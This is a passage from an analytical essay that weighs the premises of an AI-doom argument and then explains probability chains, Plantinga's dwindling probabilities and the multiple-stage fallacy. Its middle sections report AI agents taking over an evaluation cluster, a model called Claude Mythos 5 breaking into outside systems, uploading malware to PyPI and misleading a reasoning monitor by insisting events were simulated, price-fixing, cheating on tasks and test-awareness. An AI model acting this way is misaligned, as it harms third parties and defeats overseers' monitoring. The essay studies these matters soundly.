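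The claim that most goals favour power is the one that Turner and colleagues' theorem might support. Thorstad has further objections to using it this way, besides his Dreamland example, and they start from how the theorem defines power:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect from there onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Roughly, an agent has power if it is well placed to get whatever it might want.

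Someone who learns to swim gains power in this sense, and nobody else loses any. In one of Thorstad's examples, an AI gains power by putting itself in a good position to save the whales. To conclude that humans would lose control, we must also assume that the AI's goals go better without humans in charge and that it cares too little about people to hold back. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best policies would gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they didn't prove it. Thorstad points out that their result about avoiding shutdown would explain why an AI already set on disempowering people is hard to stop, but not why it would want to disempower them.

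He argues that his complaint about counting reward assignments also applies to people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, each with its own large negative number, three quarters of the ways to shuffle the four numbers rank a crime highest, up from half with two options. Yet the old lady is hardly in more danger, because the danger depends on which values his upbringing was likely to produce. For an AI, it depends on training, which Turner's model leaves out. Applying the theorem to real systems therefore requires a looser premise about training, close to Bensinger's second one.

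*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea. It shows that power, measured in several ways, is to some degree useful across many goals, but argues that this predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. That seems plausible, because an agent with modest power still has to worry about how others will react. It also limits what experiments can show, because nobody can safely offer a test system absolute power.

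Agents' behavior can also provide weaker evidence about the premise. We should become more confident in it if agents keep acquiring resources after they have everything they need for a task, or resist shutdown when the task doesn't require it. We should become less confident if increasingly capable agents keep finishing their work and stopping, even with unguarded resources in reach. The most discussed case so far is the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

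Those two exceptions are what the premise predicts for stronger systems, so the incident doesn't test the most important part of the premise. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a different reason for calm, which is that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. This objection is weaker because Bensinger's argument doesn't require volition and still applies to an agent that hacks into a database because training taught it a useful tactic.

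### Will it have the values its developers intend?

Bensinger thinks that nobody could give an early AI system all of humanity's core values, and that giving it even enough of them to make it safe would be very hard. His claim is about the system's goals, not its knowledge of human values. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still benefit from understanding people if there were people to deal with.

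Yudkowsky often uses evolution to argue that training may select for one thing and produce a system that wants another. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but the humans it produced want other things, such as ice cream. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the probability of doom at about 5%, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that evolution could shape only our reward circuits and our way of learning, not our values themselves. He compares this to trying to make a plane land at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. Training, he argues, adjusts an AI's values and thinking directly, and uses huge amounts of text in which people act on human values.

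The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in his 2025 review of the book, quoted by the political site CPAML. He called the book "disappointing" and also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares blurred the difference between a misaligned AI and a catastrophically misaligned one, and that they assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities. A defender of the book replied that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all the hopeful claims together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he hadn't been arguing against a 10% chance, and that the book wasn't arguing for one. Both could be right, because objections like MacAskill's can be strong enough to rule out 95% confidence in doom but not 10%.

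Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions far better than the simple systems in the usual cautionary tales, such as an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave the right moral reasons. But Bensinger grants that a capable AI will understand morality. The dispute is about whether it will act on that understanding, and in at least one case a model did not. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices during a business test, after earlier describing the practice as unethical.

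Accidents have provided better evidence than conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. It then uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

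Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation. In July Anthropic had accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after rerunning the model from different points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended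 limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents give Bensinger's premise some support. Mythos 5 gave less weight to harming strangers than to solving a puzzle, and the company's pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. But every model in the four incidents kept to its assigned exercise, and none tried to hide what it had done. The doom argument needs what Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting", meaning that an AI gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity. Stealing a password to win a game is a much smaller fault, and treating the two as the same is the mistake MacAskill complained about.

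The trend since then is encouraging but hard to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a real simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models only did so after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their behaviour there may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. Pope's advice for avoiding bad values is not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers often train against reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. Christiano has also seen that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

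No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, but if the evaluation group METR is right, this is almost no evidence about the models' values. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its summer models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no cuts.

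We should become less confident in the values premise if researchers learn to read a model's aims from its internals, find that they are the intended ones, and then correctly predict how the model behaves in new situations. We should become more confident in it if models misbehave more as they become more capable, despite more alignment training, or if their misbehaviour starts to serve aims unrelated to the assigned task. For now, the measurements are too crude to settle much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to pass the tests.

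### How capable will early systems become?

Capability is much easier to measure than values, and the 2026 evidence on this premise has favoured the pessimists. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same investigation, agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

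For Bensinger's premise to hold, developers would have to get from human-level science to something much stronger within about five years, and AI that speeds up AI research would help them do it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They point out that AI went within a year from never having won a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

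Go is a favourable example, though, because it has fixed rules and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. METR's figure also comes from well-specified tests, and AI may improve fastest at that kind of work. Defenders can answer that much AI research also takes place on computers and gives quick results, so the speed-up could come there first and reach biology later. It is harder to know whether shortages of computing power or good ideas would slow it down. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, METR saw no such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

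This disagreement, at least, should be settled soon. If the speed-up grows over the next year or two, we should become more confident in high early capability, and if it fades as the easy improvements run out, we should become less confident. Neither result would show that the systems can kill everyone, the part of the premise that titotal wanted stated separately.

### Would it win?

Bensinger argues that AI would win a conflict with humanity because the main obstacle to decisive new weapons is thinking, which AI could do in abundance. He suggests it might build microscopic machines that work on the same principles as living cells. An AI with an internet connection could also earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making genetic material to order, without meeting them. He thinks other powerful AIs wouldn't save us, because they would have no reason to intervene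 if they didn't care about people. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, similarly expects that the systems that might emerge once AI improves itself could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". However, titotal thinks the chance of an early rogue AI winning is quite low.

One objection is that weapons also take experiments, materials and time, and that people would have many chances to notice the attempt and stop it. Bensinger's side replies that a clever enough AI would see those chances too and wait until they had passed. The reply may be true, but it makes the claim harder to test, because if only weak or careless systems act early, we can learn little from their failures about a strong and patient one.

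Some evidence exists about the early moves of such a contest. Mythos 5 began with no money, phone or email address, and it got round each obstacle. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and nobody noticed until August, although the model had made no effort to hide it. Defences have improved since. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this sort of behaviour, and that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that nothing was real misled the monitor too.

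Exercises that pit strong AI agents against prepared defenders could move people's credence in either direction. They would show who wins a fight over a company's network. Nobody can run such an exercise for a fight over the world, so near-certainty that the AI would win, or that it would lose, has to rest on general reasoning about what intelligence can do.

### Will a breakthrough come in time?

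Half of this premise is about politics, which is easy to observe. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, which suggests some restraint. A binding international limit with inspections should make us much less confident that coordination will fail, while another year of voluntary promises should make us a little more confident that it will.

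A breakthrough in alignment would be harder to recognise, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to seize control. They could miss a real breakthrough or wrongly believe they had made one.

Bensinger words this premise more strongly than he believes it. He writes "very likely" in the list, but in his commentary he only weakly predicts that neither kind of breakthrough will happen. He thinks the argument would still work with a weaker premise, because a breakthrough might not be big enough to avert catastrophe. That is fair, but the weaker premise is that no *sufficient* breakthrough will come, and to judge it we need to know how big a breakthrough would have to be. That depends on how hard it is to give an AI safe values.

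Pope's view suggests a more serious objection, that alignment may not need a breakthrough and humanity could survive without one. New techniques for making AI more capable have mostly worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expects the remaining problems to be ordinary engineering. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise looks like progress of this kind. A pessimist will reply that 30% would be a terrible failure rate for a system able to do irreversible harm, and that the next reduction may be harder to achieve than the last. A few more generations of models should show whether the rate keeps falling, at least in tests.

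Predictions that coordination will fail are also unusual because the people making them are trying to prove themselves wrong. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, and they publish their arguments partly to bring one about. Convincing more people makes coordination less likely to fail.

### Are present models evidence about later ones?

Much of the evidence above comes from systems far weaker than the ones that worry Bensinger. Some defenders of the doom argument expect AI to look fine until the catastrophe, because a system that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can win. If they are right, good behaviour now is poor evidence against their argument. It seems to follow that bad behaviour now is poor evidence for it too, and that no one can consistently cite the bad behaviour while dismissing the good.

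A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a model would pass a test of good behaviour 95% of the time whether or not the doom theory is true, the ratio is 1 for both a pass and a failure, so neither result should change anyone's mind about the theory. If the theory makes a pass more likely than its rivals do, for example because it predicts that the model will deceive its testers, a failure counts slightly against it.

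But suppose the model would pass 90% of the time if the theory is true and 99% of the time if it is false. A pass then has a ratio of 90/99, or about 0.91, which moves someone from 50% to 48%. A failure has a ratio of 10, which moves them from 50% to 91%. So a person can consistently treat failures as strong evidence and passes as weak evidence, provided that they expected failures to be rare, and much rarer if the theory is false. Ten independent passes would still together move the same person from 50% to 28%. Anyone whose P(doom) jumped because of the summer's incidents should therefore have been lowering it during the years without such incidents.

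Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount those incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* before asking how the book has aged. They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. How much this behaviour supports the book depends on how surprising it would be if the book were wrong. Christiano thinks present training methods produce models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. An optimist could agree, expect such behaviour from badly chosen rewards, and hope to fix it with better ones. The likelihood ratio is not much above 1 for that optimist, but it is a good deal higher for someone who had expected training on human text to produce decent agents without much further effort.

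Parts of the theory also apply to present systems, and some of these have been tested. In 2019 it was reasonable to fear that getting an AI to do what people mean, rather than what they literally ask for, would take years of new research. But fairly simple training on human feedback was enough to produce useful chatbots. That counts against any version of the values premise in which human wishes are almost impossible to convey. Some pessimists reply that they never expected a clever system to fail by taking requests too literally, and that they expected trouble from systems that act independently and understand their own situation. The agents of 2026 fit that description better than chatbots do, and more trouble has come with them. This is a modest success for the pessimists, though these agents still fall well short of superintelligence.

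How far such evidence applies to future models depends on how smoothly AI changes. It can make us fairly confident about a slightly more capable model, but it is a poor guide to a very different one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. That fits with his fear of future models only if he expects something important to change in between. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sudden jump of this kind without arguing for it.

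Even if progress is smooth, safety tests could become less reassuring as AI systems become more dangerous, because models may get better at recognising when people are testing them. Mythos 5 was already more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. The more a model's behaviour depends on its audience, the weaker the evidence of safety from a passed test, though a failed test is still informative.

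Christiano knows this evidence as well as anyone and finds it alarming. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Raising that estimate to 95% requires confidence about the matters in the last column of the table, which lists the premises from easiest to hardest to test.

| Premise | What people can test now | What they can't test in advance |
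|---|---|---|
| Early systems will be highly capable | the pace of research, and how much of it AI speeds up | whether that ability is enough to kill everyone |
| No breakthrough will come in time | laws, treaties and company commitments | whether an alignment method will keep working on much stronger systems |
| The AI won't have the intended values | behaviour in tests and accidents, and the effects of training | the values of a system that can hide them |
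| It will seek power over people | whether agents gather resources they don't need or resist shutdown | what it does when near-absolute power is within reach |
| It would win (titotal's missing step) | contests between AI attackers and human defenders over computer networks | a conflict with all of humanity |

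## How doubt about premises carries over to the conclusion

Even if every premise in that table is probable, the conclusion may not be, because small doubts add up. How much they add up to depends on how the premises are connected.

### Adding up the doubts

Start with a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion can't be false if all its premises are true. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, so a premise at 95% has an uncertainty of 5%. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

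u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Suppose an argument has ten premises, each 95% likely to be true. Their chances of being false sum to 50%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 50% likely. Out of 100 equally likely ways the world might be, each premise is false in five. At most fifty of the 100 can therefore have a false premise, and the number reaches fifty only if no two premises are ever false together. In the rest, all ten premises are true and so is the conclusion.

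Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the same result with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as their matchbox. Their lengths total 1.7, so if both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. Likewise, if two premises are 90% and 80% likely to be true, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

If ten premises are each 95% likely, the probability that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. If the premises are statistically independent, it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. Independence means that learning whether some premises are true doesn't change the probability of the others, which is a stronger condition than each premise being able to fail while the others stay true. If the premises are either all true or all false, the probability is 95%. Saying only that each premise is 95% likely therefore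 leaves the probability of all ten anywhere from 50% to 95%. With two premises, the range is only 90% to 95%. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a similar effect in several standard forms of argument, where extra premises lead to less precise conclusions.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add that the worst case is always possible if the conclusion doesn't follow without every premise. A conclusion that needs twenty premises, each 95% likely, could therefore have a probability of zero. But many arguments don't need all their premises. In their example, pollsters telephone 1,000 people and 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being false. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so its probability could also be zero. The conclusion that at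 least 600 are Democrats fails only if thirty or more of the 629 answers are false. On average about six of them will be, so the chance of thirty or more is at most 21%, however the errors are correlated. This conclusion is therefore at least 79% likely, and almost certain if the errors are independent. Adams and Levine treat independence as an assumption about the world that needs its own evidence.

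This reasoning applies only if the argument is valid. Edgington supposes that Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Mary is then at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If the same numbers describe tennis matches, we can't conclude anything about Mary's chances against Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Adding a premise can make the argument valid, but the new premise adds its own uncertainty.

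### The chain rule

To find the probability that several premises all hold, without assuming independence, multiply them in this way:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of premises. "P(B given A)" is the probability of B assuming A is true, so each new factor is the probability of a premise assuming all the earlier ones are true.

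Suppose a jar contains sweets that are all one colour, and you think red, green and blue are equally likely. The chance that the next ten sweets you draw will all be blue is one in three. The first draw contributes a factor of one third, and each later draw contributes a factor of 1, because if the first sweet is blue, the other nine are certain to be blue too. Using one third for every draw would wrongly give one in 59,049.

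Multiplying the probabilities of premises as if they were independent can also give too high an answer. If two sisters share a car, and each has a 50% chance of driving it to a different city tonight, the chance that both do so is zero, not the 25% that multiplying gives.

The doom argument may contain connections of both kinds. If alignment is very hard, an early system is less likely to have the intended values and a breakthrough is less likely to come in time, so those two premises tend to be true together. But if early systems become frighteningly capable, governments may be more willing to act, making coordination less likely to fail. A reader who multiplies separate estimates of these premises can't tell whether the result will be too low or too high.

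If you judge each of ten premises 95% likely *given all the earlier ones*, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This is true even if the premises depend on one another, because each 95% already takes the earlier premises into account. Such judgements are hard to make well, which is part of the dispute over what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

### A floor under the conclusion

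Even a correct product is only the probability that *all the premises hold*. The conclusion may be true for other reasons, so its probability can be higher. The law of total probability counts both cases:

P(C) = P(C given all premises hold) × P(all hold) + P(C given some premise fails) × P(some fails)

If you are 30% sure that all the premises of a valid argument are true, and think the conclusion would be 20% likely if some premise were false, your credence in the conclusion should be 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 44%. Someone who stopped at 30% would be assuming, probably without noticing, that the conclusion must be false whenever a premise is false. The conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, depending on how likely it is if some premise is false.

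The 20% is an average over the different ways the argument could go wrong. If the doom argument fails because nobody ever builds a sufficiently capable AI, extinction through AI is very unlikely. If it fails because such an AI does not aim to kill people, the AI could still cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else. Suppose these failures are equally likely, and the chance of extinction is 2% after the first and 38% after the second. The average is 20%, but a reader who learned which premise was false should change their estimate to 2% or 38%.

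The "1" in the sum should be lower when the conclusion is hedged. Bensinger's conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will *very likely* kill everyone. If "very likely" means 90%, a reader who is 30% sure of the premises gets 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, from the argument, and 41% in total.

Arguing against a premise therefore doesn't show that the conclusion is improbable. But a defender of the conclusion can't claim the remaining probability without giving separate reasons for the 20%.

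### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same arithmetic for a quarter of a century. In the section *Why Necessary?* of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga asks how well ordinary historical evidence can support Christianity without the help of faith. He begins with the example of a party that Paul is 90% likely to attend. Eleonore is 90% likely to come if Paul does, so she is at least 81% likely to be there. Plantinga explains in a footnote that 81% is a minimum because she might come without Paul.

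Plantinga's historical case has the same form, with more steps. He meant the probabilities to be generous and thought it ludicrous to treat them as exact.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
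| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The lowest values multiply to 0.21, and Plantinga gave 0.35 for the midpoints. He called this shrinkage the principle of dwindling probabilities and concluded that anyone with only this evidence should be agnostic.

Plantinga says that his totals are minimums. A minimum of 21% means that this chain hasn't shown Christianity to be probable, but it doesn't show that Christianity is improbable. Replying to the philosopher Richard Swinburne in *Rationality and public evidence*, Plantinga (2001) made the more careful claim that such arguments show at most that Christian belief is not wholly improbable on public evidence. Even that claim is too strong if the chain leaves out other routes to the conclusion or relevant evidence.

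Swinburne's 2004 paper *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* makes both points. God might, for example, have endorsed what the church later taught without endorsing Jesus's own teachings, so Christianity could be true even if the fifth step is false. But it can't be true if the first step, that God exists, is false, so Christianity can't be more probable than God's existence. A doubtful step therefore limits how probable the conclusion can be if the conclusion itself requires that step, but not if only this particular argument does.

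Swinburne also denies that long chains must be weak. Suppose you check 90 widgets at random from a box of 100 and all of them are red. He suggests that the probability that the whole box is red is about 90%, although this takes ten further steps, one for each unchecked widget. Laplace's rule, the updating formula for the bent coin, gives nearly the same answer. The next widget is red with probability 91/92. If it is red, the one after that is red with probability 92/93, and so on up to 100/101. These multiply to 91/101, or about 90%. The chain is strong because each red widget makes the next more likely to be red. Swinburne points out that if length alone ruined an argument, it would ruin most of history and science.

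The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009), in *The Argument from Miracles*, accept that the probability of God's existence sets an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection when both are based on the same evidence. But they object that Plantinga set the first probability in his chain, that God exists, before considering the testimony that people had seen Jesus alive after his death. If that testimony is strong evidence for the resurrection, it is also evidence for God, so the limit rises.

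They illustrate this with an email. Suppose you have never heard of Plantinga, and you give a low probability, say 5%, to the existence of a philosopher with that name, post and reputation. Then you receive an email in his name. He can't have written it unless he exists, but it would be absurd to cap the probability that he wrote it at 5%, because the email is evidence that he exists. If such an email is 200 times as likely to arrive if he exists as if he doesn't, the odds that he exists rise from 5:95 to 1,000:95, a probability of about 91%. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, describes Plantinga's mistake as confusing a prior probability, held before taking in a piece of evidence, with a posterior probability, held afterwards.

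The philosopher Thomas Crisp tried to defend the objection by arguing that the mere existence of some god gives us little reason to expect this particular testimony, so the testimony can't raise the probability that a god exists by much. Even a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 50% only to 67%. McGrew answers that evidence can strongly favour a claim even if that evidence would be unlikely were the claim true. An observation with a one-in-a-thousand chance if the claim is true and a one-in-a-million chance if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

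The McGrews are right that Plantinga's first number doesn't logically limit what the evidence could show. The historical evidence could still be weak, because its strength depends on how likely the testimony would have been without a resurrection, and we can't get that figure from the rules of probability.

Sceptics about AI can make the same mistake. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 20% chance to AI greatly speeding up AI research within ten years. They can't still use that 20% to limit the probability of the doom argument now that METR has found such a speed-up at Anthropic. Pessimists also have to update on evidence such as the early success of chatbot training.

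### Chains and separate lines of evidence

Although extra steps weaken an argument, additional reasons for its conclusion can strengthen it, by an amount that depends on how independent they are. Suppose you think it 10% likely that a bridge has collapsed, and then three people tell you that it has. Each report, taken alone, is ten times as likely if the bridge has collapsed as if it hasn't. If the three people saw the bridge independently, their reports together are 1,000 times as likely if it has collapsed, and your credence should rise from 10% to 99%. If the second and third are only repeating what the first told them, the three reports together are still ten times as likely, and your credence should rise to only 53%.

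Arguments for the same conclusion are not independent if they share an assumption. Suppose several arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough to prove the conclusion. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound grows quickly with their number. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that is 60% likely to be true. If it is true, each argument has a five-in-six chance of being sound, and if it is false, none of them is sound. Each argument still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is sound cannot exceed 60%, however many there are.

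| Number of steps or arguments | Chain, each step 90% likely given the earlier ones | At least one sound argument, if independent | At least one sound argument, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% | 60% |

Ten arguments that share the assumption are hardly better than three, so a critic who casts doubt on it damages all ten at once.

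The comparison with evolution and the misbehaviour of Claude Mythos 5 are not fully separate reasons to expect misaligned superintelligence, because both count for much less if training methods change greatly before anyone builds one. The optimists' reasons overlap too. Trust in companies' tests and in later fixes assumes that people will have time to notice a problem and respond, and AI's need for people to do physical work helps mainly by giving them that time. Most fundamentally, each side's reasons may all depend on that side's general way of thinking about AI.

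### Before doing the arithmetic

Before multiplying probabilities or counting reasons, a reader should ask whether the conclusion would follow if every premise were true. In Bensinger's argument it would, largely because his fourth premise links the others to the conclusion, so any doubt about that link is doubt about the fourth premise.

How much doubt carries over also depends on whether the conclusion requires the premise. Extinction through AI requires one or more systems able to cause it, so doubt about that ability carries over in full. Doubt about whether an AI would have the goal of killing people carries over only in part, because AI could cause extinction without that goal.

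The reader should then check that each probability in a chain assumes the earlier premises are true, and that all of them take account of the same evidence. If the argument consists of several reasons instead of a chain, the reader should look for an assumption that more than one of them depends on.

This example assumes that extinction would be certain if the five premises that lead to Bensinger's conclusion, and the one titotal says is missing, were all true. A reader who thinks extinction is 20% likely if any premise fails must be 87.5% sure that all six hold to conclude that extinction is 90% likely. That requires an average probability of about 97.8% for each premise, given that the earlier ones hold. If the reader has a good separate argument that extinction is 60% likely even when a premise fails, the required average drops to about 95.3%.

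## Whether splitting an argument into stages biases the answer

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the gathering of delegates, and a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6%.

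Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't by itself show that Silver reasoned badly. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points to better evidence from March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for any case in which someone splits an event into stages, multiplies badly chosen probabilities and gets a number that is far too small.

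### How the multiplication goes wrong

Yudkowsky blames three faults. One is that forecasters estimating a stage don't fully assume that the earlier stages went through, although the chain rule requires them to. A Trump who has already won several states is a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through it.

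Another fault is to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage as Silver described it. Yudkowsky, writing before the convention, didn't think this fault had much effect on Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The remaining fault is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose a commuter gets to work on time 97 days out of 100. If she is asked for the chance that each of twelve steps goes right, such as her alarm ringing or her finding her keys, she may say 95% each time. Her answers multiply to 54%. A sceptic who wants a lower number can add more steps. Yudkowsky points out that the market's 74% implied roughly 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, and that anyone who had given those figures without a market to cite would have sounded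 overconfident.

If we replace Silver's last two 50% guesses with the market's single figure of 74%, his forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Silver later suggested that he should have started at 10% to 12%, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). To reach that range, he would also have had to give Trump a little over 60% at each of the first four stages. By Silver's later standard, then, much of the error lay in his guesses about the early stages.

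According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver instead thought his biggest mistake was turning subjective odds into percentages without a statistical model. He had no model because the present nomination system dates only from 1972, which leaves little data. He had also compared Trump to earlier candidates who had faded, such as Herman Cain, and that comparison suggests a low probability even without splitting the forecast into stages.

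### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman's model had about thirty steps at which cryonics could fail.

Kaufman answers the charges in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had stated in a footnote that each step's probability assumed everything before it went well. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as doctors reviving his body directly, but he put the chance of that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He wanted cryonics to work,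 and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

He admitted one mistake, which he later corrected. His first version had so many categories of "other" trouble that the probability of failure for unlisted reasons alone came to 75%.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a more serious problem. Kaufman would be very surprised if the early steps all went well, and there would have to be a reason they did. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the later risks would be smaller too, because somebody would be paying to develop revival technology. Nobody can look for explanations like this at each of thirty steps. Kaufman accepts that the difficulty is real and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

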